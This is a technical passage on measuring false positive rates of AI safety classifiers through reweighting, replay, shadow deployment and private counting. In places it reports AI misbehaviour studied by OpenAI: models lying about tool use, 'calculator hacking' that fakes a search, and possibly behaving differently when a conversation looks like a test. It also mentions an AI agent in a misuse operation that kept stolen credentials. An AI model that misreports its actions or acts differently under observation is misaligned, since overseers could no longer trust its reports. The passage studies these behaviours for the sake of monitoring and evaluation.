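Sometimes reviewers have labelled only part of the test set, and not at random. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for this by also dividing each weight by the probability that the prompt has a label. For example, if reviewers labelled half the biology prompts but only a tenth of the coding prompts, the traffic-mix weight doubles for each labelled biology prompt and increases tenfold for each labelled coding prompt. In the three-stratum example, a labelled coding prompt would have a weight of 19.4.

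This only works if, within each group, the choice of which prompts to label was unrelated to whether the classifier had made a mistake. Reviewers who looked mainly at coding prompts that users complained about would still overestimate the FPR.

### When a kind of traffic is missing from the test set

Suppose a fifth of real traffic consists of long agent sessions, and the proxy has none. The corrected FPR on the other four fifths is 0.234%, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.234%, or 0.19%, to the overall rate. The agent sessions could contribute anything from zero, if the classifier never flags them wrongly, to 20 percentage points, if it flags them all. The overall FPR is therefore between 0.19% and 20.2%.

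Reweighting can't narrow this range, because the test set contains no agent prompts. The calculation still produces an estimate of 0.234% with an ordinary-looking margin of error. Effective sample size doesn't reveal the missing prompts either, because it depends only on the weights of the prompts in the test set.

A developer can look for kinds of traffic missing from the test set by running the source classifier on both real and test prompts. Real prompts that it identifies as real with near certainty probably have no close counterpart in the test set. An automated system can then group these prompts by subject and format to show what is missing. An outsider can compare the test set with the published usage categories, but this is much cruder.

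Additional evidence can narrow the range in several ways:

| What the tester adds | Resulting range for the overall FPR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19% to 20.2% |
| An assumption that the classifier flags at most 8% of benign agent requests, as in biology | 0.19% to 1.8% |
| A test of 300 benign agent requests with no flags | 0.19% to 0.39% |
| A production flag rate of 0.5% on agent requests | 0.19% to 0.29% |

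The third row uses the rule of three, which puts the FPR on agent requests below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the 300 requests are independent and typical of real ones. The range includes uncertainty about the missing traffic but not the sampling error in the rest. Even so, 300 new prompts improve the estimate more than any amount of reweighting. The last row uses the flag rate as a ceiling, which only the developer can do.

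Reweighting also fails if the same request has a different correct label in the test set than in production. Białek and colleagues call this concept shift and note that their method doesn't work under it. One cause is a change of policy, which testers can handle by relabelling the test prompts. Another is missing context, which is harder to handle. The same sentence might be benign when the attached file is a school essay but not when it is a list of stolen passwords, so the test prompt has to include everything the classifier sees in production.

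### Estimating errors without labels

#### Label-shift methods

Label-shift methods estimate the base rate of harmful requests from a classifier's output alone, and go back at least to 2002. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is a recent example. The simplest version has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (detection rate − FPR)

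The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier had an FPR of 0.05% and a detection rate of 80% in testing, and it flags 0.13% of production traffic. The estimated base rate is then 0.1%, which implies a precision of about 62%.

This doesn't help estimate the FPR, because the formula assumes the FPR is the same in production as in testing. If the production FPR were 0.1%, the true base rate would be 0.04% and the precision 23%. The method would count the additional false positives as harmful requests.

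The results from Tehabsim and colleagues show how large this mistake can be. With the Dolly threshold and the Llama-2 model, MTK flagged about 5% of benign Dolly prompts, 96.5% of attacks on average, and 23.6% of benign ToxicChat prompts. From these figures, the formula gives a base rate of (23.6 − 5) / (96.5 − 5), or about 20%, for a set of prompts that contains no attacks.

The formula can at least show when the FPR from testing is too high for production. If the production flag rate were 0.04% and the FPR from testing were 0.05%, the estimated base rate would be negative. Apart from sampling error, this could only happen if the FPR were lower in production than in testing.

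#### Confidence-based methods

A confidence-based estimate of the FPR uses the probability of harm that many classifiers output for each request. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 90% of the requests given a 90% probability are harmful. Each flagged request then adds one minus its probability to the expected number of false positives. For three flags with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%, the expected number is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.8. The estimated FPR is the total over all flags divided by the expected number of benign requests.

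Białek and colleagues tested this approach and importance weighting on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets, with tasks such as predicting income and employment. They also tested a combined method that uses importance weights to calibrate the probabilities for production data. The table gives the average error of each method, in units of the random variation expected in a batch of 2,000 cases. If a model's performance varied only by chance, a method that assumed no change would have an average error of about 0.8.

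| Method | Error in estimated accuracy | Error in estimated F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that performance hasn't changed | 1.68 | 2.54 |
| Confidence only | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Importance weighting | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Both combined | 0.99 | 0.91 |

(The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate.) These results are good, but safety classifiers are a much harder case because the probabilities have to be accurate for very rare errors. At an FPR of 0.05%, a batch of 2,000 benign requests contains one false positive on average.

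Guard models' confidence scores usually aren't well calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The best model for checking prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

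If the classifier is overconfident about the requests it flags, the estimated FPR will be too low. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 8,000 of 10 million requests, and 60% of the flagged requests were benign. If it gives the flagged requests an average probability of 95% of being harmful, the estimate is 400 false positives instead of 4,800. The estimated FPR is then 0.004%, one twelfth of the true value.

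Developers can recalibrate the probabilities, for example by temperature scaling, which makes them all more or less extreme by a common factor. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), this improved calibration without changing the false positive rate. But recalibration requires labelled examples, and if these come from the proxy, the probabilities may still be wrong in production.

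#### A second model that checks the verdicts

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft tried a different approach for traffic that people aren't allowed to read. They trained or prompted a separate model to read a request and a classifier's verdict and predict whether the verdict was right. To imitate a move to unfamiliar traffic, they tested this model on each of 13 public datasets in turn, after developing it on only the other 12.

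The predictions were useful for ranking verdicts. With the best pairing of models, the fifth of verdicts ranked highest were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth ranked lowest. But the predictions were poor as probabilities. Even in the best version, confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 21 points. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average, but checking whether they did would require labels.

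The approach also did worst on OpenOrca, the only wholly benign dataset and so the one that matters most for an FPR. Versions that improved on simply trusting the classifier in 11 of the 13 datasets did not improve on it there. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that their method is better for ranking verdicts than for estimating overall accuracy. A developer could still use the ranking to sort flags into bands, then have people, or a stronger automated judge if people aren't allowed to read the traffic, label a random sample from each band.

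*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared many label-free methods and found that the best ones generally combined confidence with dispersity, meaning how widely a model's predictions spread across the classes. The combination seems less promising for a safety classifier, which has only two classes and should put almost everything in one of them.

### When an estimate expires

The mix of requests changes with the day of the week, the time of year and the time of day. Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. A developer should therefore sample traffic over whole weeks and avoid basing an annual figure on an unusual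 week.

Some changes in how people use AI last. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic between November and February, while coding continued to move to the API. New products can also change the mix of requests. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia use rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026.

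A big change in traffic can have little effect on the FPR. In the three-stratum example, moving 15 percentage points from coding to chat lowers the FPR only from 0.234% to 0.222%, much less than the change from moving a single point from chat to biology. A drift detector that measures only how different the new traffic looks would rate the 15-point move as far more serious than the one-point move. Białek and colleagues criticize drift detection in general for not showing the size, or even the direction, of the effect on performance. It is better to recalculate the weighted FPR with the new shares and see how much it changes.

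Developers can monitor several signals without labelling anything, but each has a blind spot:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | Growth in a heavily blocked subject | New kinds of request within a subject |
| Flag rate in each topic | A rise or fall in blocks | Whether the blocks are correct |
| Distribution of classifier scores | More requests close to the threshold | Whether those requests are benign |
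| A source classifier trained on old and new traffic | New formats, languages and subjects | Whether they affect blocking |

All four signals can stay the same while the FPR rises. Suppose a classifier flags 0.08% of requests, of which 60% are benign, giving an FPR of 0.048%. Then an attack campaign ends while benign security questions with similar wording become more common. If the flag rate stays the same but 90% of flagged requests are now benign, the FPR has risen by half, to 0.072%. A policy change can have the same effect immediately, even if the traffic doesn't change.

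Detecting these changes requires new labels, but not many. If reviewers labelled 50 random flags each month, they would almost certainly notice the benign share rise from 60% to 90%. A developer that can't read its flags can't run this check, so it should set an expiry date for its estimate, and replace the estimate sooner if the classifier or the policy changes.

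## Replaying past traffic and running the classifier silently

A developer that may lawfully read some of its users' conversations can use real traffic instead of substitute data. It can replay stored requests through the new classifier and count how many would have been blocked. It can also use shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything. A replay can take as little as a day, while a shadow deployment takes weeks but uses current requests and the production software.

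### How a replay works

1. Choose a recent period of whole weeks and draw user messages at random from people who allow this use of their data. Remove names and account details automatically.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. If the classifier also reads replies, have the model it will guard write a new one.
4. Run the complete classifier system at its planned thresholds. Log each stage's score, the final verdict, the subject, and the versions of the classifier and the policy.
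5. Have reviewers with permission to read the conversations label a random sample of the flags.
6. Calculate the FPR from the flag rate and the share of flags that are benign.

Drawing messages at random gives a rate per request. Drawing one message from each of many random conversations gives long conversations too little weight, because a conversation with 50 messages counts the same as a conversation with one.

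Retention rules limit how far back the sample can go. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, reviewers also have to finish labelling before the oldest ones disappear.

### The 0.38-point rise in refusals

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. In its announcement, Anthropic described this rise as not statistically significant. The paper shows 95% intervals as error bars but doesn't give their values.

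An increase of 19 refusals could be due to chance, depending on how often the model refused without the classifiers. Suppose it refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations without them and 119 with them. If these were two independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.19 to +0.95 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so chance could explain the increase. By this method, 19 extra refusals are statistically significant only if the model alone refused fewer than about 38 conversations.

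But both figures came from the same 5,000 conversations, and a classifier can add refusals but not remove any. If Sharma and colleagues also used the same replies for both figures, as they did in a separate test on chemistry questions, then the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The exact 95% interval for 19 out of 5,000 is 0.23% to 0.59%, well above zero. The rise was therefore probably real, and the error bars hid it because they were calculated as if the two refusal rates were unrelated.

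A reviewer could have made a rough estimate of the false positive rate by spending an hour or two sorting the 19 refusals into right and wrong ones.

The right sample size depends on the rate being measured. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which a replay of 100 conversations would have revealed. Measuring a rate of 0.38% to within a fifth of its value takes about 25,000 conversations.

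A random sample also contains few requests from the subjects where most blocks occur. In the chemistry test, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. If chemistry makes up 1% of production traffic, a random sample of 5,000 conversations would include about 50 on chemistry, and the classifiers would block one or two of them. The developer should draw extra conversations from such subjects and reweight the results.

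### How accurately a replay predicts the next release

OpenAI has tested replay as a way to forecast misbehaviour by models, though not blocks by classifiers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) applied the method of Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat test to OpenAI's own traffic. Each new ChatGPT model wrote the next reply in conversations with its predecessor, and a judge model measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the judge measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic.

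The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4, in the second and third weeks after its release.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They registered their final forecasts, made with an improved version of the method, on 20 April. Although this was after the release, nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them.

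OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

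The study compared the replay forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The other used Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the 20 categories. The table shows how often the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the real rate.

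| Change in the real rate since the previous model | Replay beat the previous rate | Replay beat Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 categories | 4 of 4 |
| By less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

In the registered test, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It did better than the Challenging Prompts baseline, but Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes.

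Replay was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replay forecast was 198.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own traffic. Because the requests and the model were the same as in production, any remaining gap came from the replay software. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

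### What carries over to forecasting blocks

Blocks should be easier to forecast than misbehaviour if the classifier reads only requests. The developer doesn't need to generate new replies, and a stored request should get the same score as in production if the classifier receives the same files and conversation history. The main remaining error comes from changes in what people ask, and it could exceed a factor of 2.5 because false positives are concentrated in a few subjects.

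An exchange classifier also needs replies from the model it will guard, so its results depend on the replay software too. The model might reply differently when a conversation looks like a test, which could change the classifier's verdict. Replay largely avoids this problem. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all of those from conventional test sets.

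Registering forecasts would work just as well for blocks. Before launch, the developer would write down the expected FPR for each subject, the policy and labelling instructions, and the dates of the traffic it will use to check the forecast. The developer should also compare the forecast with the FPR from the previous release. A new classifier has no previous rate, but if only the guarded model is changing, the old rate may predict the new one about as well as a replay does.

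OpenAI's error figures don't account for labelling mistakes. The same judge measured both the forecast and actual rates, so if it missed half the cases in each, the rates would still match. A forecast FPR could likewise match the measured FPR while both were wrong.

### How shadow deployment works

1. Send a copy of the live traffic to the new classifier, and leave the existing safeguards in charge of blocking.
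2. Log the time, the subject, each stage's score, the verdict, its position in the conversation, and whether the existing safeguards blocked the exchange.
3. Continue for several whole weeks.
4. Each week, have reviewers label a random sample of the would-be blocks from customers whose conversations they may read.
5. Calculate the FPR for each subject and for the traffic as a whole.

Reviewers have more evidence than in an audit of live blocks. The user got a normal answer, so reviewers can see the complete exchange and what the user did next. Exchanges that the existing safeguards blocked are an exception. They may have no reply for the new classifier to classify, so the developer should count them separately.

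Cunningham and colleagues ran a classifier silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That period included the end-of-year holidays, when people probably do less coursework and office work than usual.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* doesn't separate correct flags from mistaken ones, so its 0.05% figure is close to a ceiling on the FPR. The paper calls this figure the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is accurate only if nearly all the flags were mistakes. They may have been, since few people ask a chatbot about weapons of mass destruction, but a small labelled sample would have settled the question. If reviewers had found that 160 of 200 randomly chosen flagged queries were harmless, the estimated FPR would be 0.04%, give or take 0.003 percentage points.

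Anthropic also describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This comparison is weak because the two classifiers covered different subjects, and because the older figure came from a sample of conversations and the newer one from a month of queries. If a conversation contains five queries on average, flags on 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations. The new system's rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% refusal rate that a later version of the older design had in production.

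Saved scores let a developer calculate how many requests a different threshold would have flagged. In a two-stage system, this works only for traffic that reached the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues' first stage passed on only about 5.5%, so a developer can't tell from the log what would happen if it passed on more. A developer can find out by sending a small random sample of the remaining traffic to the second stage.

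### What both procedures miss

#### Users who opted out

OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT traffic included only users who allow their data to be used to improve models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, Codex, and conversations with attached files. Leaving out files could matter a lot when estimating how often a classifier blocks, since files can trigger it too.

Shadow deployment can also cover customers whose conversations nobody may read, if their contracts allow automated screening. The developer can calculate a flag rate for these customers but can't determine which flags are false positives. Suppose customers whose conversations reviewers can read send 60% of benign requests and have an FPR of 0.03%, while the others have an FPR of 0.12%. The overall FPR is 0.066%, more than twice the 0.03% that reviewers would find.

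#### New uses

Neither procedure can include requests that people will make only once a new model is available. Suppose a more capable model raises biology's share of benign requests from 0.5% to 2%, and the classifier wrongly flags 8% of benign biology requests. The increase would add about 0.12 percentage points to the FPR, which is more than the total flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment.

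Using the most recent traffic reduces the error from gradual changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. But even recent traffic leaves out customers who arrive after it was collected.

#### Retries and rephrasing

When the classifier runs silently, users still get an answer, so nobody retries after a flag. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05% of first attempts and, after launch, half of the people it blocks resend the request each time, and the classifier blocks it again. Each original mistake then produces 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two flags on average, and mistaken blocks make up about 0.10% of logged requests. If people instead rephrase and get through, the mistake harms them much less. A shadow deployment can't show how people will respond to blocks, so its FPR describes first attempts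 only.

#### Long agent sessions

In shadow deployment, an agent carries on after a flag that would have ended its task. Suppose a harmless session has 60 steps and the classifier flags steps 10, 30 and 50. The shadow log shows three false positives in 60 steps, or 5%. With blocking on, the session might stop at step 10, giving one false positive in ten steps, or 10%, and the user would lose the remaining 50 steps. The developer should log where the first flag in each session falls to learn how many tasks blocking would stop and how much work they had left.

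Replaying agent sessions is harder, because a new model may take different steps and need results from tools that the old model never used. OpenAI tried having another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model then tried to tell the real version of each session from the simulated one. Without extra information, the simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results, and read-only network access, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing. This is promising, but few customers give a developer that much access to their code and systems.

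### Checking the forecast with a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer turns on blocking for a small random group of users, runs the classifier silently for everyone else, and enlarges the group in steps. The developer should assign whole users or organisations to the group rather than individual requests, since retries and agent sessions involve many requests from the same user.

Comparing the two groups provides evidence that a silent classifier can't. The flag rate on first attempts should start out similar in both groups. If it later falls in the group with blocking, users may be avoiding certain subjects or taking them to another product. The developer can also compare how many tasks people finish, how often they resend a request and how many cancel their accounts.

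With a small group, you can detect only large errors in the forecast. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a week and the expected flag rate is 0.05%. A group with 1% of the traffic produces about 50 flags a week, which is enough to detect a doubling but not a 10% increase. A group with 10% of the traffic produces about 500, which narrows the margin of error to about 9% of the count if the flags don't cluster among a few users.

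The developer should set a stopping rule before the first stage. For example, it could stop enlarging the group if the FPR in any major subject is clearly more than twice the forecast. Reviewers have to label flags throughout, because the FPR can rise while the flag rate stays steady. Labelling is harder in the group with blocking, where there may be no answer to read unless the developer lets some blocked requests through.

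Automatic alarms for changes in traffic can show when new labels are needed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such alarms on four classifiers in 800 runs. The alarm went off after the change in 91.5% of runs, but also in 5.6% of matching runs without a change. At that rate, a developer watching 20 subjects separately should expect about one false alarm even if nothing changes.

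A random group of existing users still doesn't include people who will come for the new model, so the developer needs to repeat the measurement after full release. OpenAI's check of GPT-5.4 covered days 7 to 21. The developer should also measure blocks separately in the first week, because newcomers may leave before day 7 if the model keeps blocking their work.

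## Measuring private traffic without reading it

Some customers let automated systems screen their traffic but don't allow the developer's staff to read it. The developer can still collect statistics from this traffic, such as how many requests its classifier flagged. It can also learn how many flags were wrong if a person or system with access to the conversations labels the flagged requests and reports only the totals.

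### Getting a count out

#### Plain counters

The simplest method is a counter. The software keeps one total of the requests it screens and another of those it flags, and discards each request after counting it. Measuring a flag rate p with a standard error of s takes p(1 − p) / s² independent reports. For a rate of 0.05% and a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, that is about 200,000, close to the number of test prompts calculated earlier.

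A plain counter is usually enough when the developer hosts the model. The classifier already runs on the developer's servers, so customers just have to trust the developer to keep only the totals. More elaborate methods are useful when the classifier runs in a customer's own data centre or on a phone, or when several developers want a joint figure without showing each other their own. They also help when the totals themselves are sensitive. For example, a law firm may not want anyone to know that it set off the biological weapons filter three times in the week it took on a new client.

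#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each report from the people who add them up. The customer's software writes 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, splits that number into two random-looking shares, and sends them to two servers run by different organisations. Here is an example with three reports, keeping only the last three digits of every sum:

| Report | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
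|---|---|---|
| 1 (flagged) | 637 | 364 |
| 0 (not flagged) | 212 | 788 |
| 0 (not flagged) | 905 | 095 |
| Total | 754 | 247 |

The two totals add up to 1,001, or 1 after dropping the leading digit, so the classifier flagged one of the three requests. Neither server can tell which one, because a share of 637 is equally likely for a 0 and a 1. Real systems use much larger numbers so that the count of flagged requests never wraps back to zero.

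The result is exact, so 200,000 reports are still enough. But the protection fails if the two organisations compare their shares, so an organisation with no reason to help the developer, such as a privacy charity, should run the second server. A faulty or malicious program could also send shares that add up to 500 instead of 0 or 1. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) shows how the servers can jointly check that a report is valid without learning its contents.

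#### Noise on the total

Exact totals can still reveal one customer's number of flags. If 200 customers had 41 flags between them, and the same group without one bank had 38, anyone who sees both totals knows that the bank had three.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to a total before publication. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Adding or removing one report can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1.

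For a count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution and has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, that is 1.4 flags, however many reports there are. With a million reports and a rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags about 500 requests, and the sampling error is 22.36 flags. The noise raises the total error to 22.40 flags, a negligible increase.

Protecting a person instead of a single request requires much more noise. Someone who sends 1,000 requests could change the count by up to 1,000, so the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 1,400 flags, nearly three times the 500 real ones. The developer can reduce it to about 14 flags by counting at most ten requests per person, chosen at random. Heavy users then have less weight than they do in real traffic, so the result is closer to an average over users than a rate per request.

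Each release also weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. If the developer publishes a figure every week at ε = 1, the total ε for someone who uses the service every week could reach 52 after a year, which guarantees almost no privacy. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many figures to publish.

#### Noise on each device

With central noise, whoever adds it sees the exact total first. Randomised response avoids this by adding the noise to each report before it leaves the customer's device. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965 as a way to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. At ε = 1, a common version works like this:

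1. The device records whether the classifier flagged the request.
2. With a probability of e / (1 + e), or 73.1%, it reports the truth. Otherwise it reports the opposite.
3. The developer counts the "flagged" reports and corrects for the known share of false ones.

If λ is the share of "flagged" reports and p is the true flag rate, then

λ = 0.731p + 0.269(1 − p)

p = (λ − 0.269) / 0.462

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to a labeller whose error rates are deliberate and exactly known. With a true rate of 0.05%, 26.917% of the reports are "flagged", compared with 26.894% if the classifier had flagged nothing. The developer has to measure that difference of 0.023 percentage points precisely, which takes an enormous number of reports. The variance of λ is λ(1 − λ) / n, and dividing by 0.462 magnifies the standard error, so the number needed is

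n = λ(1 − λ) / (0.462² × s²) = 0.1967 / (0.2136 × 0.00005²) ≈ 370 million

That is about 1,800 times as many as direct counting needs. A service with 10 million requests a week would take 37 weeks to collect them, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the classifier.

Raising ε reduces the number but gives up most of the privacy:

| ε | Chance that a device reports the truth | Reports needed | Chance that a "flagged" report is a real flag |
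|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 370 million | 0.14% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73 million | 0.37% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 7.8 million | 2.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 330,000 | 60% |

For such a low rate, randomised response makes sense only if the service is huge and customers won't trust anyone else with their verdicts. Otherwise, secure aggregation and central noise work well together. Each server adds its own noise to its total before releasing it, so nobody sees the exact count. The developer needs only slightly more than 200,000 reports.

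### Who labels the flags

All of these methods count both correct and incorrect flags, so on their own they give only an upper bound on the FPR. To get the FPR itself, a person or program inside the private system has to sort the flags into benign and harmful and report a second count.

Protecting the second count requires a much smaller increase in sample size than protecting the first, because benign requests are common among flags. As calculated earlier, 200 labels are enough to estimate a benign share of 60% to within 6.8 points. With randomised response at ε = 1, the same margin takes about 970 labels, which is about five times as many, compared with 1,800 times as many for the first count. A developer can therefore use a plain counter for the flags and a more private method for the labels.

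#### The customer's staff

A customer's employees may already read its conversations, and they know things the developer doesn't. If a colleague asked the model how to break into a server, they can check whether the request was part of an authorised test.

Suppose 50 customers with similar numbers of flags each label a random 20. If the labels were independent, the 1,000 labels would estimate a benign share of 60% with a margin of error of 3 points. But flags from the same customer tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same customer, the 1,000 labels give only as much information as about 345 independent ones, and the margin grows to 5.2 points. Adding customers would reduce the margin more than collecting extra labels from the same ones.

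A company's staff may also define "benign" differently from the developer. Suppose a classifier flags 0.08% of requests. Under the developer's policy, 60% of the flagged requests are benign, 25% are legitimate security work that the policy forbids, and 15% are attacks. If the staff count all legitimate work as benign, the estimated FPR is 0.068% instead of 0.048%. The labelling form should therefore have separate questions for whether the work was legitimate and whether the policy allows it.

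Customers also have an interest in persuading the developer to block less, and an employee who is misusing the model might be the one labelling the flags.

#### A judge model in a sealed environment

A judge model can label far more flags than a company's staff would want to read. To keep the conversations private, the developer can run the judge in a sealed environment using confidential computing:

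1. The processor sets aside memory that even the machine's operator can't read.
2. It signs a fingerprint of the program loaded there, a step called remote attestation.
3. The customer compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has inspected, and releases the key to its conversations only if the two match.
4. The judge labels the flags, and the program outputs only the totals.

Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such techniques can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because any change to the judge changes the fingerprint, so customers have to inspect the program again.

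Running the judge in a sealed environment also makes it harder to check. Correcting its errors requires some human labels, and if the developer can't read the flags, those labels have to come from the customer's staff or from other customers' traffic, where the judge's error rates may differ. It is probably best for the judge to label every flag and the customer's staff to label a random sample of a few hundred. An outside auditor's test could also run in the same environment.

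#### Summaries of clustered conversations

Anthropic's Clio system shows analysts patterns in how people use Claude without showing them the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each. The system drops clusters that come from too few people, and another model checks the rest for private information. These precautions don't give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, as differential privacy does.

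Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's assessments of which conversations were concerning with the results from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, and found several kinds of false positive. The classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, because the CVs contained personal information. They also misclassified some programming questions about security or web scraping as hacking, and flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also missed some harmful content when a user asked for a translation.

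A developer can use findings like these to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how often the errors happen. An analyst could get a rough rate by running a system like Clio only on flagged conversations and labelling whole clusters. Suppose that of 8,000 flags, 4,000 fall in clusters that look clearly benign, 2,500 in clusters that look clearly harmful, and 1,500 in clusters that are mixed or too small to show. The benign share is then between 50% and 69%, and with a flag rate of 0.08%, the FPR is between 0.040% and 0.055%. This would be a good result for an analyst who has read no conversations, though it relies on the clusters being as uniform as their descriptions suggest.

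This method is most likely to fail on borderline requests. The summary "asks about growing viruses in cell culture" could describe a student's homework or the start of something dangerous, and it may leave out the detail that would show which. Removing small clusters can also hide rare mistakes. Clio recovered the topics of a synthetic set of conversations with 94% accuracy, but sorting conversations by topic is easier than judging whether a policy allows them.

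Clio also needs access to the conversations. Anthropic can run it on Claude.ai conversations, which it retains, but under a zero-retention agreement no conversations remain to cluster unless the customer stores them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for private monitoring

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a system that monitors stored conversations without letting the developer's staff read them. Neither company presents its system as a way to measure false positives, but both systems involve automated checks and the customer's staff in handling flagged material.

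Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. Conversations are stored in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer can hold the encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the window.

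When EFS detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the case contains no prompts or responses and that the team can load it into its existing security alert software. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment. Anthropic might therefore not even have a count of flags from those customers unless the provider shares it.

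OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in August 2026. Its API documentation describes two versions. In one, the customer provides the storage and keeps its zero-retention agreement. In the other, OpenAI stores encrypted conversations on its own infrastructure, and its staff can't review them unless the law requires it.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's guide for customers who provide their own storage. PSP saves an exchange when a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage for 30 days, while OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the exchange's location.

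| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
| Who gets the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff see | Anthropic's announcement describes no signal to them | The alert's category and severity |
| How the developer could learn that an alert was wrong | No route described | The customer may share content in an appeal |

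OpenAI can therefore count alerts by category. It is less clear whether Anthropic can do the same, although it runs the detection itself for customers who buy directly from it.

#### A different task from blocking

Both systems look across many interactions for misuse that individual requests may not reveal. Axios quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Pogorelec mentions an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

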